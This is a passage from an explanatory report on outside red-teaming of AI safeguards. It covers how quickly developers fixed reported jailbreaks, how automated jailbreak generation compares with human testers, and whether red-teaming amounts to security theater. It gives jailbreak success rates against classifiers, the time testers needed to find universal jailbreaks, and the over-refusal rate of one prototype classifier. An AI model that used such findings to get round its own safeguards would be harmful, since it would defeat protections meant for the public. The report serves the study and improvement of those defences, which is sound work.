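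Results from outside testing would be easier to judge if developers published how many people took part, how long they worked, what they had achieved on earlier models and what they were not allowed to try. Sharma and colleagues published much of this for the private bounty, which is why outsiders can find the bounty's weaknesses.

### Do reports lead to fixes?

In several cases, an outside finding clearly led to a change.

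| What outsiders found | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo gave legal advice | The documentation | Less than two days |
| A way past GPT-5's real-time safeguards | OpenAI mitigated it before release | Unknown |
| A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anthropic added a classifier | 19 days from suspension to return |
| Jailbreaks of Anthropic's early classifiers | Anthropic redesigned them | About ten months from the open challenge to the trial of the final version |

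These times aren't comparable, because rewriting a document is much easier than redesigning a safeguard. The cases are also unrepresentative, because developers and testers like to publicise fixes, and Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 until it had satisfied the US government. Anthropic also deployed earlier versions of its classifiers while it worked on the redesign, so some protection arrived sooner than the table suggests.

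Testers' experience is more mixed. Even FAR.AI gets no promise that developers will act on its reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers alone decide when to update their safeguards. Less well-connected groups are unlikely to get better treatment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish repair times. Without that data, outsiders can't tell how common long delays are.

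Average repair time would need careful definition, since a developer could lower it by fixing easy flaws quickly and leaving out the hard ones. A better measure would be the share of serious reported flaws that the developer had fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days, with an outside tester confirming each fix. Developers could produce this figure with little extra work, as they presumably track their own repairs.

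### People and automated attackers

Developers can also test their safeguards with software that generates attacks, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. Before the open challenge, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Sharma and colleagues also found that no technique got the model to answer all ten test questions, which suggested that the classifiers protected against universal jailbreaks. Within a week of the challenge opening, people had found a universal jailbreak in what was probably a similar system.

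The automated test was still useful because it measured a large improvement more precisely than a few hundred people could have. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the safeguards being tested. Zou argues that tests like this create a false sense of security. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers also need regular testing by people, because a safeguard can become too closely fitted to the attacks in a test set.

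Automated testing works best against weak safeguards. FAR.AI's search found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 but none in GPT-5.6 Sol, although at least one exists. A search like this can therefore reveal that a model is badly protected, but finding nothing doesn't show that the model is safe.

AI agents may be catching up with human red-teamers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan, agents did better than most human professionals at breaking into a real computer network, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells an attacking agent, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study also tested attacks on a network rather than on a model's safeguards, so it doesn't show that agents are better jailbreakers. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same model, budget and deadline, and have the same judges count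 the jailbreaks.

For now, the strongest attackers seem to combine human skill and automation. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers used automated tools, and Gray Swan trains its attacking agent on the attacks contestants invent. Groups that only write prompts by hand will probably find less and less work on well-defended models, while those that can direct automated attacks and recognise unusual weaknesses should remain useful.

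### Is it security theater?

Feffer, Sinha, Lipton and Heidari titled their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theater is protection that looks reassuring but achieves little. It is reasonable to suspect red-teaming of this, because a developer can choose the testers, the target and the definition of success, then announce that its model passed.

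A test is more than theater if it could have embarrassed the developer and something changed afterwards. Anthropic's open challenge meets both conditions because people beat the system in public, the company published the result and it later redesigned the classifiers. The DEF CON event also meets them, though modestly. An announcement that nobody found a universal jailbreak in a given number of hours is much closer to theater when it omits who tried and what they were allowed to do.

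According to Latent Space, BT6's leaders regard guardrails as security theater that "punishes capability while doing nothing for real safety". The 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's prototype supports the claim that guardrails punish capability, but the final version's 0.05% shows that a safeguard needn't make a model much less useful. Even so, people who do legitimate work on a restricted subject may get refusals far more often than the average user.

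The best-defended models are hard to jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers blocked most attacks that the model alone would have allowed, and testers who found a universal jailbreak in an older version of the classifiers needed 27 hours on average, by their own estimates. Cybercriminals have complained that working jailbreaks are hard to find. A determined expert can still get past the defences, but many would-be criminals lack both the skill and the patience.

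BT6's leaders have a better argument about open models, which they expect to catch up with commercial ones. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a perfect classifier on Claude would not stop someone who could get the same help from an open model. Safeguards on a commercial model protect the public only from what that model can do and open ones can't. If an open model can do the same things a year later, the safeguards give people a year to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the open model will be able to attack.
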